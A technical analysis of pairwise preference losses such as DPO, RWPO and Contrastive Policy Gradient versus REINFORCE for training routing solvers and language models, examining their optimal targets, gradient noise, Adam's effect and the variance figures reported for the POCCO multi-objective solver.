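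They nearly concede this point in an appendix, where they note that the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models can express a near-certain preference only through an infinite difference in implied reward. They suggest using the exponential function instead, but this makes the loss on a pair −βm, which has no minimum, so it moves training further from the stated optimum.

The loss can still be a reasonable way to train a solver. Users want a solver that always builds the shortest tour, and the fading weight slows the approach to that policy. The small-margin expansion can also explain why Pan and colleagues measured higher entropy early in training, but the derivation doesn't establish that the loss maximises entropy-regularised reward.

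### Preferences that do follow the model

With noisy labels of the right kind, a pairwise loss does recover the regularised optimum. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for the same loss without a reference model. They assume that action a beats action b with probability

σ(c[Q(a) − Q(b)])

where Q is an action's long-run value, including future entropy bonuses, and c measures how consistently the judge picks the more valuable action. The policy must be able to give every action any positive probability, and the pairs are uniformly random.

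The loss then has a single minimum, where the model's probability for each pair matches the judge's. This requires β times the margin to equal c times the difference in value, so the policy is proportional to exp(cQ/β). This policy maximises expected reward plus an entropy bonus with weight β/c. It also minimises the loss on every pair separately, so sampling doesn't have to be uniform.

Pan and colleagues' labels come from a judge who never errs. This corresponds to an infinite c in the formula, so the entropy weight β/c falls to zero.

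Khorasani and colleagues' experiments mostly fall outside their theorem. On six simulated control tasks, their method matched or exceeded Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method with an entropy bonus, but they always labelled the action with the higher estimated Q as the winner of each training pair. In a grid-world test, they simulated Bradley-Terry judges but took the majority vote of 500 of them. With a reward difference of 0.5, a single judge picks the higher-reward option 62% of the time, while the majority picks it practically always.

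Labelling pairs by their Q values avoids the problem with the rare large reward. Q is an average over future outcomes, so B, worth 10, would be preferred to A, worth 1. The conflict between the targets comes from comparing single outcomes. However, estimating averages requires numerical rewards, so this method doesn't support the paper's conclusion that training can drop those rewards without losing performance.

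For DPO, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a further condition. DPO's derivation starts from expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The best policy for that objective has a margin of

reference margin + (reward gap)/β

If the reference model gives the worse answer a much higher probability, this margin can be negative, and the best policy still gives the worse answer the higher probability. By the paper's theorem, DPO and the penalised objective are equivalent only if the margin is positive on every pair.

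That condition concerns whether the optimum ranks the answers correctly, not whether DPO reaches it. Suppose the reference margin is −10, the reward gap is 2 and β = 1. The penalised objective has its optimum at a margin of −8. If the better answer wins 88% of comparisons, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, DPO's loss is also lowest at −8, which is 2 above the reference margin. The two methods therefore agree even though the condition fails. If the better answer always wins, DPO keeps raising the margin, and the two methods disagree whether or not the condition holds.

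The paper's claims about the practical consequences are better supported. In this example, the model would have to raise the margin by 10 to make the two answers equally likely, and by then the pair weight is only 0.00005. The paper also cites Fisch et al. (2024), who found that DPO's implied rewards tend towards infinity, often leaving even the preferred answers with almost no probability. Stored datasets make this more likely because they often contain only one label for each pair, and a single label looks the same as a preference that always holds.

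### RWPO

Zhang and colleagues developed Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization (RWPO) for problems where solutions can differ greatly in value. In the orienteering problem, for example, a traveller on a limited budget chooses which sites to visit and collects a prize at each. Their motivating example uses two pairs of solutions at β = 0.05. The first has a reward gap of 10 and nearly equal probabilities, and the second has a reward gap of 0.01 and a margin of −50. The sigmoid factors are 0.50 and 0.92, so the pair with the smaller reward gap gets almost twice the weight.

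The remedy is the weight described earlier, 1 + g, where g is λ times the reward gap divided by the batch's average gap. For small margins, the 1 contributes the win-rate gradient and g contributes the gradient of the expected reward. The expected update is

2β∇W + (βλ/D)∇E[r]

where D is the average gap. A larger λ therefore shifts the target from the win rate towards the expected reward.

With the loss for the opposite order included, as in the experiments, the pair weight is

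β[(1 + g)σ(−βm) − σ(βm)]

which is βg/2 at a margin of zero. The win-rate part has cancelled, and what remains is leave-one-out REINFORCE with its rewards divided by the average gap. Zhang and colleagues treat the opposite-order loss as a regulariser and exclude it from their comparison with policy gradients. It turns out to be the part that brings the two methods into line.

In the choice between A and B, with λ = 0.5, the value used for orienteering and knapsack problems, the first version has a mean gradient of +0.09 at β = 1 and still favours A. The version with both orders has a mean gradient of −0.11 and favours B. It restores the target, but its noise-to-signal ratio is 23.2, the same as for REINFORCE, because its weights are proportional to the same reward gaps.

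The opposite-order loss also gives each pair its finite target, βm = log(1 + g), but a policy generally can't meet all these targets at once, so training results in a compromise between them. If three solutions are spaced one average gap apart and λ = 1, the targets for βm are 0.69 for each neighbouring pair and 1.10 for the outer pair. Margins add up, so meeting both neighbouring targets would put the outer pair at 1.39.

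Zhang and colleagues link the two expected gradients theoretically by bounding the distance between them. This distance is at most G × E|c₁ − c₂|, where G is an upper bound on the length of s − s′, c₁ is the reward gap and c₂ is the RWPO pair weight without the opposite-order term. Their analysis also leaves out the partial length normalisation used in training.

This bound does not separate differences in direction from differences in scale. At β = 0.05 and λ = 1, a pair whose gap of 1 equals the batch average and whose margin is zero has c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.05. Under the bound, this counts as an almost complete mismatch, although a larger learning rate would correct it. Zhang and colleagues say that the link "does not establish strict superiority, improved expected return, or convergence".

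Their results show a large benefit over the unweighted pairwise loss on larger problems. The table gives the shortfall in collected value relative to conventional solvers, so negative numbers mean the network collected more value. The networks had no further training on the larger sizes.

| Problem and size | POMO | Unweighted pairwise loss | RWPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orienteering, 100 | −0.05% | −0.38% | −0.46% |
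| Orienteering, 500 | 19.77% | 56.04% | 7.70% |
| Orienteering, 2,000 | 40.39% | 70.60% | 19.28% |
| Knapsack, 200 | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Knapsack, 500 | 0.04% | 15.28% | 1.42% |
| Knapsack, 1,000 | 1.44% | 42.88% | 1.82% |
| Knapsack, 2,000 | 9.02% | 55.60% | 2.92% |

POMO, which trains with REINFORCE, beat RWPO on knapsack problems with 500 and 1,000 items. Those POMO results come from its developers' published models, so the training was not matched. RWPO doesn't always beat the unweighted loss either. On a prize-collecting problem with random prizes and 500 nodes, RWPO had a gap of 27.7%, compared with 27.4% for the unweighted loss.

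The training curves are more direct evidence of the change of target. On orienteering with 100 nodes, the best solution in each group was about equally good with and without the reward weights, but the group average fluctuated under the unweighted loss and stayed steady under RWPO. A win rate counts a very bad solution as one more loss, no matter how bad it is, so the unweighted loss does not protect the average from such solutions.

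### APO2CS

Yang and colleagues restore less of the gap in *APO2CS*. For equally likely solutions, the largest gap in a group gets at most twice the weight of a near tie. That can't reverse a 90% win rate, so the method would still choose A over B. Its target remains mostly the win rate, which does little harm in the paper's routing and knapsack problems, where every solution has a fixed value.

On 100-city travelling-salesman problems, the gap-weighted loss gave tours 0.36% longer than the reference solver's, compared with 0.59% for a version with binary labels. That binary version is a weak baseline, though. In the same paper's main comparison, POMO reached 0.43% and Pan and colleagues' binary-label method reached 0.17%, so gap weighting alone did worse than Pan and colleagues' method.

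The full method reached 0.10% by adding a second loss that compares segments of tours by their length. When Yang and colleagues trained with the segment comparisons alone, tours were 29.5% too long. The solver had learned to build short segments that won those comparisons but didn't combine into a short tour.

### Contrastive Policy Gradient

An earlier method keeps the whole reward gap and has the regularised optimum as its exact target. Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, maximise, for each pair,

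(r − r′)M − κM²/2

where κ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from a reference model, and M is the difference between the two answers' log-likelihoods, each measured relative to that model. The pair's contribution to the update is

(r − r′ − κM)(s − s′)

The weight reaches zero when M equals the reward gap divided by κ, which is the margin of the policy that maximises expected reward minus the drift penalty. Unlike the log(1 + g) targets in RWPO, these margins are additive across pairs, so one policy can meet all of them.

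With on-policy samples and a reference model that treats all solutions equally, the expected update is exactly 2∇E[r] + 2κ∇H, and the entropy term no longer relies on a small-margin approximation. Because the objective is linear in the reward, only the average gap matters when rewards are random, so the method would choose B.

Flet-Berliac and colleagues also prove that the optimum stays the same when the pairs come from stored data, provided that the data and the reference model cover the same set of answers. Ordinary REINFORCE doesn't have this property. Scores from stored samples don't average to zero, so an arbitrary baseline changes the target. The pairwise gradient needs a baseline equal to the average reward over the data, including the drift penalty, and subtracting one sample's penalised reward from the other's supplies it automatically.

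This brings back the noise that the sign and the sigmoid had suppressed. The weight has no upper limit and scales with the units of the reward. In the A/B example, starting from equal probabilities and the same reference model, the noise-to-signal ratio is again 23.2.

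## When lower gradient variance makes training faster

A noisy gradient slows training because it requires smaller steps. How much smaller depends on the noise relative to the mean gradient, so lower variance helps only if the mean gradient hasn't shrunk along with it.

### The progress one step can guarantee

Let J be the objective that training tries to raise, such as the expected reward. J is *L-smooth* if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. A step of size α along a sampled gradient g then satisfies

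J(θ + αg) ≥ J(θ) + α ∇J·g − (L/2)α²‖g‖²

where the last term allows for the worst curvature that L permits. If g has mean ∇J and variance V, its expected squared length is ‖∇J‖² + V. On average, therefore,

E[J(θ + αg)] − J(θ) ≥ α‖∇J‖² − (L/2)α²(‖∇J‖² + V)

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, use this bound and credit it to Bottou and colleagues. The gain on the right grows with α and the loss with α², so some step size is best. Setting the derivative to zero gives

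α* = ‖∇J‖² / (L(‖∇J‖² + V))

and the guaranteed progress at that step size is

‖∇J‖⁴ / (2L(‖∇J‖² + V)) = ‖∇J‖²/(2L) × 1/(1 + N)

where N is the noise-to-signal ratio, V/‖∇J‖². Noise divides both the best step size and the guaranteed progress by 1 + N. Rescaling the rewards changes V and the best learning rate but not N, so V alone doesn't determine the speed of training.

In the example with rewards of 11 and 10, REINFORCE without a baseline had a ratio N of 441, so a step guarantees 1/442 of the noise-free progress. With the leave-one-out baseline and two samples, N was 1, so a step guarantees half. Removing the remaining noise could at most double the progress. When N is in the thousands, halving it nearly doubles the progress.

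These gains depend on the learning rate. At a tenth of α*, curvature and noise together reduce the gain by only 5%, so removing all the noise would barely speed up training unless the learning rate also increased. At twice α*, the bound guarantees no improvement, and reducing the noise could make the run succeed. Comparing two losses at the same learning rate can therefore hide or exaggerate a real difference in noise.

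The bound also assumes that the sampled gradient points towards ∇J on average, which the pairwise gradient generally doesn't. If its mean makes an angle φ with ∇J, the factor 1/(1 + N) becomes cos²φ/(1 + N), provided φ is below 90 degrees. In the choice between a safe option and a rare large reward, N was 2.1 for the pairwise loss and 23.2 for REINFORCE. If both mean gradients pointed along ∇J, the lower N would allow 7.8 times as much progress per step, and the pairwise loss would keep some advantage until φ reached about 69 degrees. But the two mean gradients point in opposite directions in that example, so the pairwise loss's lower noise makes training move more consistently in the wrong direction.

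### What Adam cancels

Neural solvers and language models usually train with Adam or its variant AdamW. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and takes a step of

η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant, typically 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the loss by c multiplies both m and √v by c, so the step stays the same unless the gradients are small enough for ε to matter. A constant difference in scale between REINFORCE and a pairwise loss therefore has almost no effect on training with Adam, however large it makes the difference in variance.

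Noise still slows Adam. If a parameter's gradient has a steady mean and a variance N times the square of that mean, √v settles near √(1 + N) times the size of the mean, and the average step is η/√(1 + N). At N = 441, Adam moves 21 times more slowly than it would without noise. The bound requires a 442-fold reduction in step size, so the learning rate still needs adjusting.

Outliers have a lasting effect too. With Adam's usual settings, m averages over roughly the last 10 updates and v over the last 1,000. If one gradient is 100 times its normal size, the next step is about 3.3 times as long as usual. Fifty updates later, the outlier has almost no effect on m but still inflates v, so the steps are only a third of their normal length. After 1,000 updates they are still under half. An extreme reward can cause such an outlier in REINFORCE but not in a Bradley-Terry loss, because the pair weight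 never exceeds β. An unusually large score can still cause one in a Bradley-Terry loss.

Adam can't rebalance instances within a batch because it receives only their combined gradient. If some instances have rewards in the thousands and others have rewards near 1, the instances with large rewards dominate that gradient.

The shrinking advantages that worried Pan and colleagues, however, are a slow change during training, and Adam largely compensates for them because v shrinks as well. Adam scales up the noise by the same factor as the signal, so the worry is justified only if the noise-to-signal ratio also gets worse. Adam also undoes much of the gradual decrease in the sigmoid factor when it shrinks for all pairs together.

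Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a fixed threshold, so the gradient's units matter again. In the example with the rare large reward, REINFORCE's mean gradient was −2.25, where negative values favour the risky option with the higher average. Most of that came from rare updates of −49.5. Clipping each update to a length of 1 changes the mean to +0.175, which favours the safe option, as the pairwise loss does. The pairwise updates at β = 1 are never longer than 0.5, so the same threshold leaves them unchanged. Averaging a large batch before clipping reduces this distortion.

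### Convergence rates for online DPO

The bound covers one update. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, find that the number of updates DPO needs to reach its optimum depends on how the pairs are sampled.

The setup has a finite list of possible answers, each with its own adjustable logit. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for those rewards. Training starts at the reference model with a learning rate of 1/(β² × number of answers). For each pair of answers, the policy's implied reward gap is β times its margin relative to the reference, and the error is the true reward gap minus this implied gap.

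With exact gradients and uniformly sampled pairs, every error is at most 0.588ᵀ after T updates. Shi and colleagues also construct a three-answer example in which the error can't shrink faster than geometrically. A sampler that uses the current policy to choose pairs lowers the limit to 0.611 raised to the power 2ᵀ − 1. After five updates, the limit is 0.07 for uniform sampling and 0.0000002 for the policy-based sampler.

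The difference comes from the sigmoid. DPO's average weight on a pair is proportional to

σ(true gap) − σ(implied gap) ≈ σ′(gap) × error

where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. The slope is steepest for a tie, so DPO corrects errors more slowly on pairs with a clear preference. The new sampler draws pairs roughly in proportion to 1/σ′, which cancels the slope. All the errors then shrink at the same rate, and a suitable learning rate removes nearly all of them at once. With reward gaps of at most 1, the slopes differ by no more than 27%. For a gap of 4, the slope is 14 times smaller than for a tie.

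These rates require exact gradients. For noisy gradients, Shi and colleagues prove that the new sampler brings the typical error down to 14 times the noise level. They measure noise by how much one update disturbs the implied rewards, so rescaling the loss doesn't reduce it. The theorem requires the noise to be below 1/576, which takes more than 300,000 comparisons per update even with only two possible answers and independent labels.

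The paper leaves the rate for uniform sampling with noisy gradients as an open problem. It also treats ordinary on-policy DPO as a form of uniform sampling, so this usual online method has no guarantee when gradients are noisy. Routing solvers also fall outside the theory, because their labels don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

In tests on language models, Shi and colleagues compared win rates against the reference model after three rounds of training. On the Safe-RLHF dataset, the win rate was 73.3% with pairs sampled from the reference model, 78.3% with pairs from the current policy and 80.7% with the new sampler. On a second dataset, the rates were 79.0%, 83.5% and 84.4%. Most of the improvement came from sampling pairs from the current policy. The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results.

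### Aligning DPO with the policy gradient

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski et al., 2025) uses a similar sampler to align DPO's average gradient with the policy gradient. Half the time, both answers come from the current model. Otherwise, one comes from a version of the model pushed further from the reference model, and the other from a version pulled back towards it.

Their target J is the expected true reward minus β times the drift from the reference model. For pairs sampled from the current model, the gradient of J gives each score difference a weight proportional to

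true gap − implied gap

which is the same form as in Contrastive Policy Gradient. DPO replaces this with a difference of two sigmoids. To first order, dividing that difference by the slope σ′ at the implied gap recovers the original weight, and the sampler in effect performs this division. Feng and colleagues prove that the mean DPO gradient then equals a positive multiple of ∇J plus a second-order error.

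The proof assumes Bradley-Terry labels, a bound R on the size of both true and implied rewards, and a bound on the gradients of the implied rewards. It also uses exact normalising constants, which the practical algorithm replaces with 1. The error bound is proportional to the average squared difference between true and implied reward gaps, multiplied by 0.1(1 + e²ᴿ). That factor is 0.84 for R = 1 and about 2,200 for R = 5.

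At the start of training, every implied gap is zero and the sampler is identical to ordinary on-policy sampling. A true gap of 2 is then weighted as if it were 1.52, and a gap of 10 as if it were only 2.0. The agreement with the policy gradient is therefore worst early in training, for large reward gaps that the model has not yet learned.

This theorem does not show that individual gradients are less noisy. A separate result covers the statistical error that remains after fitting the model to n labelled pairs, assuming the model can represent the true reward exactly. With this sampler, the remaining error is largest in directions where J is nearly flat, so it reduces reward only slightly, and the expected loss in J falls in proportion to 1/n.

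The same analysis finds that a comparison is most informative when the two answers are about equally good but have very different scores. This is consistent with the earlier finding that near ties add mostly noise, because the two findings concern different goals. Near ties are best for measuring a small reward gap precisely, but they provide little information about which way to change the policy to raise the reward now.

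Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in rounds, using a reward model instead of human judges. Their method reached the other samplers' final reward with about 40% less training time. However, sampling each pair takes three model passes instead of the usual two. If generating answers takes most of the compute, using 40% fewer pairs at 1.5 times the compute per pair saves only about 10%, though the method still needs 40% fewer labels. In fully online training, the final reward was almost the same as with ordinary sampling (−4.88 against −4.96), but the model drifted less from the reference (15.4 against 21.5).

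### A proposition comparing BOPO with GRPO

*Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes an explicit claim about variance in Proposition F.2. The paper adapts BOPO to language models that solve routing, graph and scheduling problems. The model samples eight solutions for each problem, and the loss pairs the best with each of the others. The loss weights each pair's term by the pair's gap in objective value divided by the average gap.

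The proposition assumes that the variance of the scores has a common upper limit for all solutions. It states that BOPO has lower gradient variance than GRPO when

Var(gap) / (mean gap)² < Var(A)

where A is GRPO's normalised advantage. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, Var(A) is 1 in every group. The condition therefore requires the standard deviation of the gaps to be smaller than their mean. Liu and colleagues expect this to hold for most combinatorial problems. But if the solutions' distances from the optimum follow an exponential distribution, an example they use elsewhere in the paper, the two sides are exactly equal.

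A more serious problem is that the condition compares the spread of the weights, not of the gradients. Suppose a group has one best solution and seven others that tie, all equally likely under the model. The gaps are identical, so the left side is zero and the condition holds as strongly as it can. Write s* for the score of the best solution and s̄ for the average score of the rest. The updates are

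BOPO: 0.5β (s* − s̄)

GRPO: 0.33 (s* − s̄)

If every group looks like this, the two methods have the same noise-to-signal ratio. BOPO's variance is 2.3 times higher than GRPO's at β = 1 and 44 times lower at β = 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues used. The condition doesn't contain β, so it can't determine which variance is lower. The formula for BOPO's gradient printed beside it also omits the factor of β.

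Liu and colleagues explain the supposed reduction by arguing that the best solution is a steadier reference point than the group mean. That depends on the distribution. With eight samples from a normal distribution, the best value has about three times the variance of the mean. If distances from the optimum are exponentially distributed, it has one eighth of the mean's variance. Even then, the lower variance doesn't by itself improve the noise-to-signal ratio of the gradient.

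### Baselines affect more than the variance

The progress bound treats every update separately. In policy training, a bad update also changes which solutions the model samples next, so two gradients with the same mean and variance can lead to different policies.

Chung and colleagues demonstrated this with three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that chose the best option only 0.6% of the time. They shifted the minimum-variance baseline up or down by 0.5, which raises the gradient variance by the same amount either way. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs ended at the best option. With the lower one, some runs settled on the option worth 0.7, because most sampled options had a positive advantage and training reinforced whichever one came up. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline failed in the same way, and Chung and colleagues proved that this can happen even where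 a baseline with higher variance always leads to the best option.

This danger remains with a pairwise loss. With that initial policy, about 99% of pairs don't include the best option, and the option worth 0.7 wins every comparison with the worthless one. Centring stops the model from reinforcing an option merely because it was sampled, but the model can still reinforce a mediocre option that beats a worse one.

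The experiment used natural policy gradient, which here divides each update by the probability of the sampled option, so a rare option can cause an enormous update. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that this method reaches the best option when the baseline is the policy's true mean reward and the learning rate follows a particular schedule. The variance is unbounded with or without the baseline, so lower variance can't explain this convergence. Once the policy chooses a mediocre option 99% of the time, that option's reward is almost equal to the mean, so subtracting the baseline leaves only a small update when the option is sampled again. Without the baseline, every repeat makes the option even more likely.

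*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) later proved that ordinary REINFORCE eventually finds the best option without a baseline or a shrinking learning rate. The proof applies to a finite set of options, each with its own logit and a different average reward, and requires a small enough learning rate. The result holds because the noise and the curvature both shrink as the policy settles. The example with rewards of 11 and 10 shows this effect for leave-one-out REINFORCE, with the local curvature in place of L.

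| Probability of the better action | Noise-to-signal ratio | Curvature | Best step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.6 | 0.072 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 49.5 | 0.0097 | 2.0 |
| 99.9% | 499.5 | 0.0010 | 2.0 |

The noise-to-signal ratio rises a hundredfold, but the best step size hardly changes because the objective flattens at the same rate. So a rising ratio late in training is not always a reason to lower the learning rate. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the convergence result to any constant learning rate. Neither result guarantees fast learning from a poor start, and both concern plain gradient steps, whereas Adam would enlarge the slowly shrinking updates again.

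*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that when the samples come from an older policy, the baseline also changes the mean gradient. Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ times the average score (the gradient of the log-probability) of the sampled answers to the mean gradient, which makes those answers more likely. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both use this to explain AsymRE, which deliberately lowers the group baseline. In both accounts, the extra term trains the model to imitate the older policy, which keeps it from drifting too far from its data. A pairwise loss has no baseline to lower, so DPO relies on its reference model to limit drift.

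## The measured variance gap on multi-objective routing problems

The measured variance gap comes from one experiment, in which Fan and colleagues (POCCO, NeurIPS 2025) recorded the gradient variance for each of the first five training batches under REINFORCE and under the pairwise loss. Their published settings are detailed enough to estimate roughly how much of the gap is a difference in scale.

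### One network for every trade-off

In the multi-objective travelling-salesman problem, each city has a separate pair of coordinates for every objective. With two objectives, a tour therefore has two lengths. Shortening one often lengthens the other, so a solver should offer a range of good compromises. POCCO splits the task into subproblems, each with its own weight vector, such as (0.3, 0.7). For each subproblem, it looks for the tour with the smallest weighted sum of lengths. At test time, it uses 101 weight vectors to cover the range between the two objectives.

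One network handles all the subproblems. POCCO is an add-on for existing solvers, and the variance experiment uses POCCO-W, which builds on a solver called WE-CA. *Rethinking Neural Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization via Neat Weight Embedding* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced WE-CA, which takes the weight vector as an input alongside the cities, so it can produce different tours of the same map for different weights. POCCO-W adds a block with four small subnetworks and a fifth path that leaves its input unchanged. A router activates two of the five for each subproblem. POCCO-W also replaces WE-CA's REINFORCE training with the pairwise loss.

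Each update starts with 64 maps and a weight vector for each. The network samples K tours per map, and the training program compares every pair of them by weighted length. The loss is the length-normalised pairwise loss, with β = 3.5 for two objectives. The optimiser is Adam with a learning rate of 0.0003. Training runs for 200 epochs of 100,000 maps, which is about 312,500 updates.

The winning tour can be worse than the losing one on one objective, as long as its weighted sum is smaller. Fan and colleagues tested a stricter rule that ignores a pair unless one tour is at least as good on both objectives. They scored the results by hypervolume, the area between the solver's set of compromises and a fixed bad reference point, scaled between 0 and 1, where higher is better. On 100-city problems, the stricter rule lowered the hypervolume from 0.7055 to 0.5601.

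They attribute the drop partly to the smaller number of usable pairs. The content of the labels is probably a bigger problem, because whether one tour beats another on both objectives doesn't depend on the weight vector. Under the stricter rule, the labels therefore don't train the network to build different tours for different weights.

### The published variances

| Cities | Batch | REINFORCE | Pairwise loss | Ratio |
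|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.054648 | 0.000314 | 174 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.039951 | 0.000252 | 159 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.019038 | 0.000191 | 100 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.009093 | 0.000115 | 79 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.010742 | 0.000104 | 103 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.474784 | 0.000142 | 3,344 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.220530 | 0.000077 | 2,864 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.140275 | 0.000048 | 2,922 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.092114 | 0.000040 | 2,303 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.065286 | 0.000031 | 2,106 |
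| 100 | 1 | 10.124832 | 0.000059 | 171,607 |
| 100 | 2 | 6.355499 | 0.000039 | 162,962 |
| 100 | 3 | 3.461700 | 0.000032 | 108,178 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.755804 | 0.000021 | 83,610 |
| 100 | 5 | 1.111246 | 0.000014 | 79,375 |

At 100 cities, the gap is about five orders of magnitude, more than the "two to four" that Fan and colleagues describe. The gap widens with problem size because, between 20 and 100 cities, the first-batch variance of REINFORCE rises by a factor of 185 while that of the pairwise loss falls by a factor of 5. Both variances drop quickly over the five batches, but REINFORCE's drops faster, so the ratio between them roughly halves.

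Their explanation is that the large variance of REINFORCE's returns passes directly into the gradient, while the pairwise loss puts relative returns inside a sigmoid and uses the difference between two length-normalised log-likelihoods.

Most of these features can't explain the gap in the first batch. REINFORCE with a group baseline also uses relative returns, and the sigmoid hardly matters yet. If an untrained network picks each next city uniformly at random, all tours of a map are equally likely, so every margin is zero and every sigmoid factor is ½. That leaves the sign of the comparison and a set of constants as possible explanations.

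### An estimate of the scale

Fan and colleagues don't break the gap down, so the figures below are calculated from their settings, not measured. The calculation assumes two objectives, an untrained network that builds random tours, and REINFORCE with the group mean as its baseline.

At a margin of zero, the pairwise loss multiplies each difference of scores by

β σ(0)/n = 3.5 × ½ / n = 1.75/n

for a problem with n cities. The variance contains the square of this factor. A REINFORCE gradient with reward gaps of about 1 would therefore have a variance larger by (n/1.75)², which is 131 for 20 cities, 816 for 50 and 3,265 for 100. The measured first-batch ratios are 174, 3,344 and 171,607. Dividing them by the scale factor leaves 1.3, 4.1 and 53.

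One constant in the loss could thus explain nearly the whole gap at 20 cities and a large part of it at the other sizes. The temperature and the sigmoid contribute a factor of 1.75 to this constant, which by itself makes the pairwise gradient slightly larger. Dividing by the number of steps contributes a factor of 1/n, which makes the gap grow so fast with problem size.

The leftover factors of 1.3, 4.1 and 53 should reflect the reward gaps, because REINFORCE multiplies each score by a difference in tour length and the pairwise loss doesn't. Chen and colleagues draw city coordinates uniformly from a unit square, where the distance between two random points has a variance of about 0.061. Part of this variance comes from how central the points are, which is the same for every tour of a map because every tour visits every city. Removing that part leaves about 0.047 per city. Weighting two objectives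 reduces this by a third on average, to about 0.031. The variance of random tour lengths on one map is then about 0.6 for 20 cities, 1.6 for 50 and 3.1 for 100.

To turn the spread into a predicted ratio, write σ² for the variance of the tour lengths, w for 1.75/n and F for a tour's percentile within its group. REINFORCE gives a tour's score the weight (r − r̄)/K, whose mean square is σ²/K². If the pairwise loss is averaged over all pairs, the weight is close to

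2w(2F − 1)/K

because a tour near the top wins nearly all its comparisons and one near the bottom loses nearly all of them. The values of 2F − 1 lie evenly between −1 and 1, so their mean square is ⅓, and the weight has a mean square of 4w²/(3K²). The predicted variance ratio is therefore

¾ σ² (n/1.75)²

The variance ratio no longer depends on the number of tours K, but it still depends on how a program averages the pairs. Pan and colleagues' published code for the single-objective loss averages over the full K × K table of comparisons, where each pair appears once and half the entries are blank. Including the blank entries in the average halves the gradient and multiplies the variance ratio by four.

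| Cities | Measured ratio, batch 1 | Predicted, average over pairs | Predicted, average over the full table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 174 | 61 | 250 |
| 50 | 3,344 | 960 | 3,800 |
| 100 | 171,607 | 7,700 | 31,000 |

With the second kind of averaging, differences of scale explain the entire gap at 20 and 50 cities but leave a factor of about 5.6 unexplained at 100 cities. With the first kind, they leave factors of 2.8, 3.5 and 22 unexplained at 20, 50 and 100 cities, respectively.

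The paper describes a third possibility, summing the losses of all the pairs. 100 tours give 4,950 pairs, so a literal sum would have about 25 million times the pairwise variance of an average over pairs. If REINFORCE still averaged over tours, as WE-CA does, the pairwise loss would have by far the higher variance. The published figures therefore suggest that the program divides by the number of comparisons at some point.

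### Does the sign reduce noise here?

The same assumptions also give a prediction for the signal. Suppose that tour lengths on a map are roughly normally distributed, which is plausible for a sum of many distances, and that a tour's average score changes linearly with its length. Replacing lengths by percentiles then changes the mean gradient so that the squared length of REINFORCE's mean is larger than the pairwise one by

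(π/4) σ² (n/1.75)²

This is almost the same factor as for the variance, since π/4 is 0.785 and ¾ is 0.75. The pairwise loss therefore shrinks the signal and the noise together. Its noise-to-signal ratio is about 5% higher than REINFORCE's, because ranks discard a little information when there are no outliers to suppress.

So for random tours of a single map, the calculation predicts no reduction in noise, even though it predicts a variance gap in the hundreds or thousands. Differences between maps could still favour the sign, because subproblems that put all the weight on one objective have about twice the reward variance of those that weight both equally, and they count for more in REINFORCE. But this effect is modest compared with that of the rare large rewards that gave the pairwise loss a real advantage in earlier examples.

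### The excess at 100 cities

The averaging convention can't explain why the largest problems stand out, because any constant factor cancels when one size is compared with another. After removing (n/1.75)², the rest of the measured gap grows about 40-fold from 20 to 100 cities, while the squared spread of random tours grows only fivefold, leaving an eightfold increase unexplained. From 20 to 50 cities, the unexplained increase is only about 1.2-fold.

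The baseline is one possible explanation for the gap. WE-CA's published algorithm samples as many tours per map as there are cities, uses their mean length as the baseline and averages the gradient over all maps and tours. Fan and colleagues define b only as "a baseline" and don't say whether their REINFORCE runs used this algorithm. Having no baseline would fit the data badly, because a random 100-city tour has a length of about 52, so uncentred rewards would have produced a gap of several million, about 39 times what they measured. The overshoot would be even larger at 20 and 50 cities.

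An inaccurate baseline could still explain the excess variance. At 100 cities, missing each map's average by 4 to 8 units would be enough, depending on how the pairs were averaged. Using a single baseline for the whole batch would not be enough, because random maps differ too little. It would raise REINFORCE's variance by only about 60% at every size.

The assumption of random tours may also be wrong. POCCO's network limits its preferences to between −50 and 50 before converting them into probabilities, whereas Chen and colleagues use −10 to 10. With the wider range, an untrained network can start with strong, arbitrary preferences for some cities. Tour lengths and scores would then differ from those of random tours, and the margins wouldn't all be zero. The effect could depend on problem size, but the published numbers aren't enough to check this.

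Chance is a weaker explanation, because the ratio at 100 cities stays above 79,000 in all five batches. But the batches come from one run, so an unusual starting network would affect all of them.

### Limits of the measurement

The paper doesn't give a formula for the variance. The formula matters because one batch normally produces one gradient, and a single gradient has no sampling variance. The program may have computed a separate gradient for each map and measured their spread, or it may have taken the variance over the roughly two million entries of a single gradient vector. The second quantity is close to the average squared entry, so it measures the gradient's size rather than how much the gradient would change with new samples.

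The choice of measure has little effect on the scale estimate, because the predicted factors for the signal and the noise are nearly equal. But the claim that the pairwise loss gives smoother updates depends on that choice, because a loss with smaller gradients would look less noisy on the second measure even if its gradients never varied.

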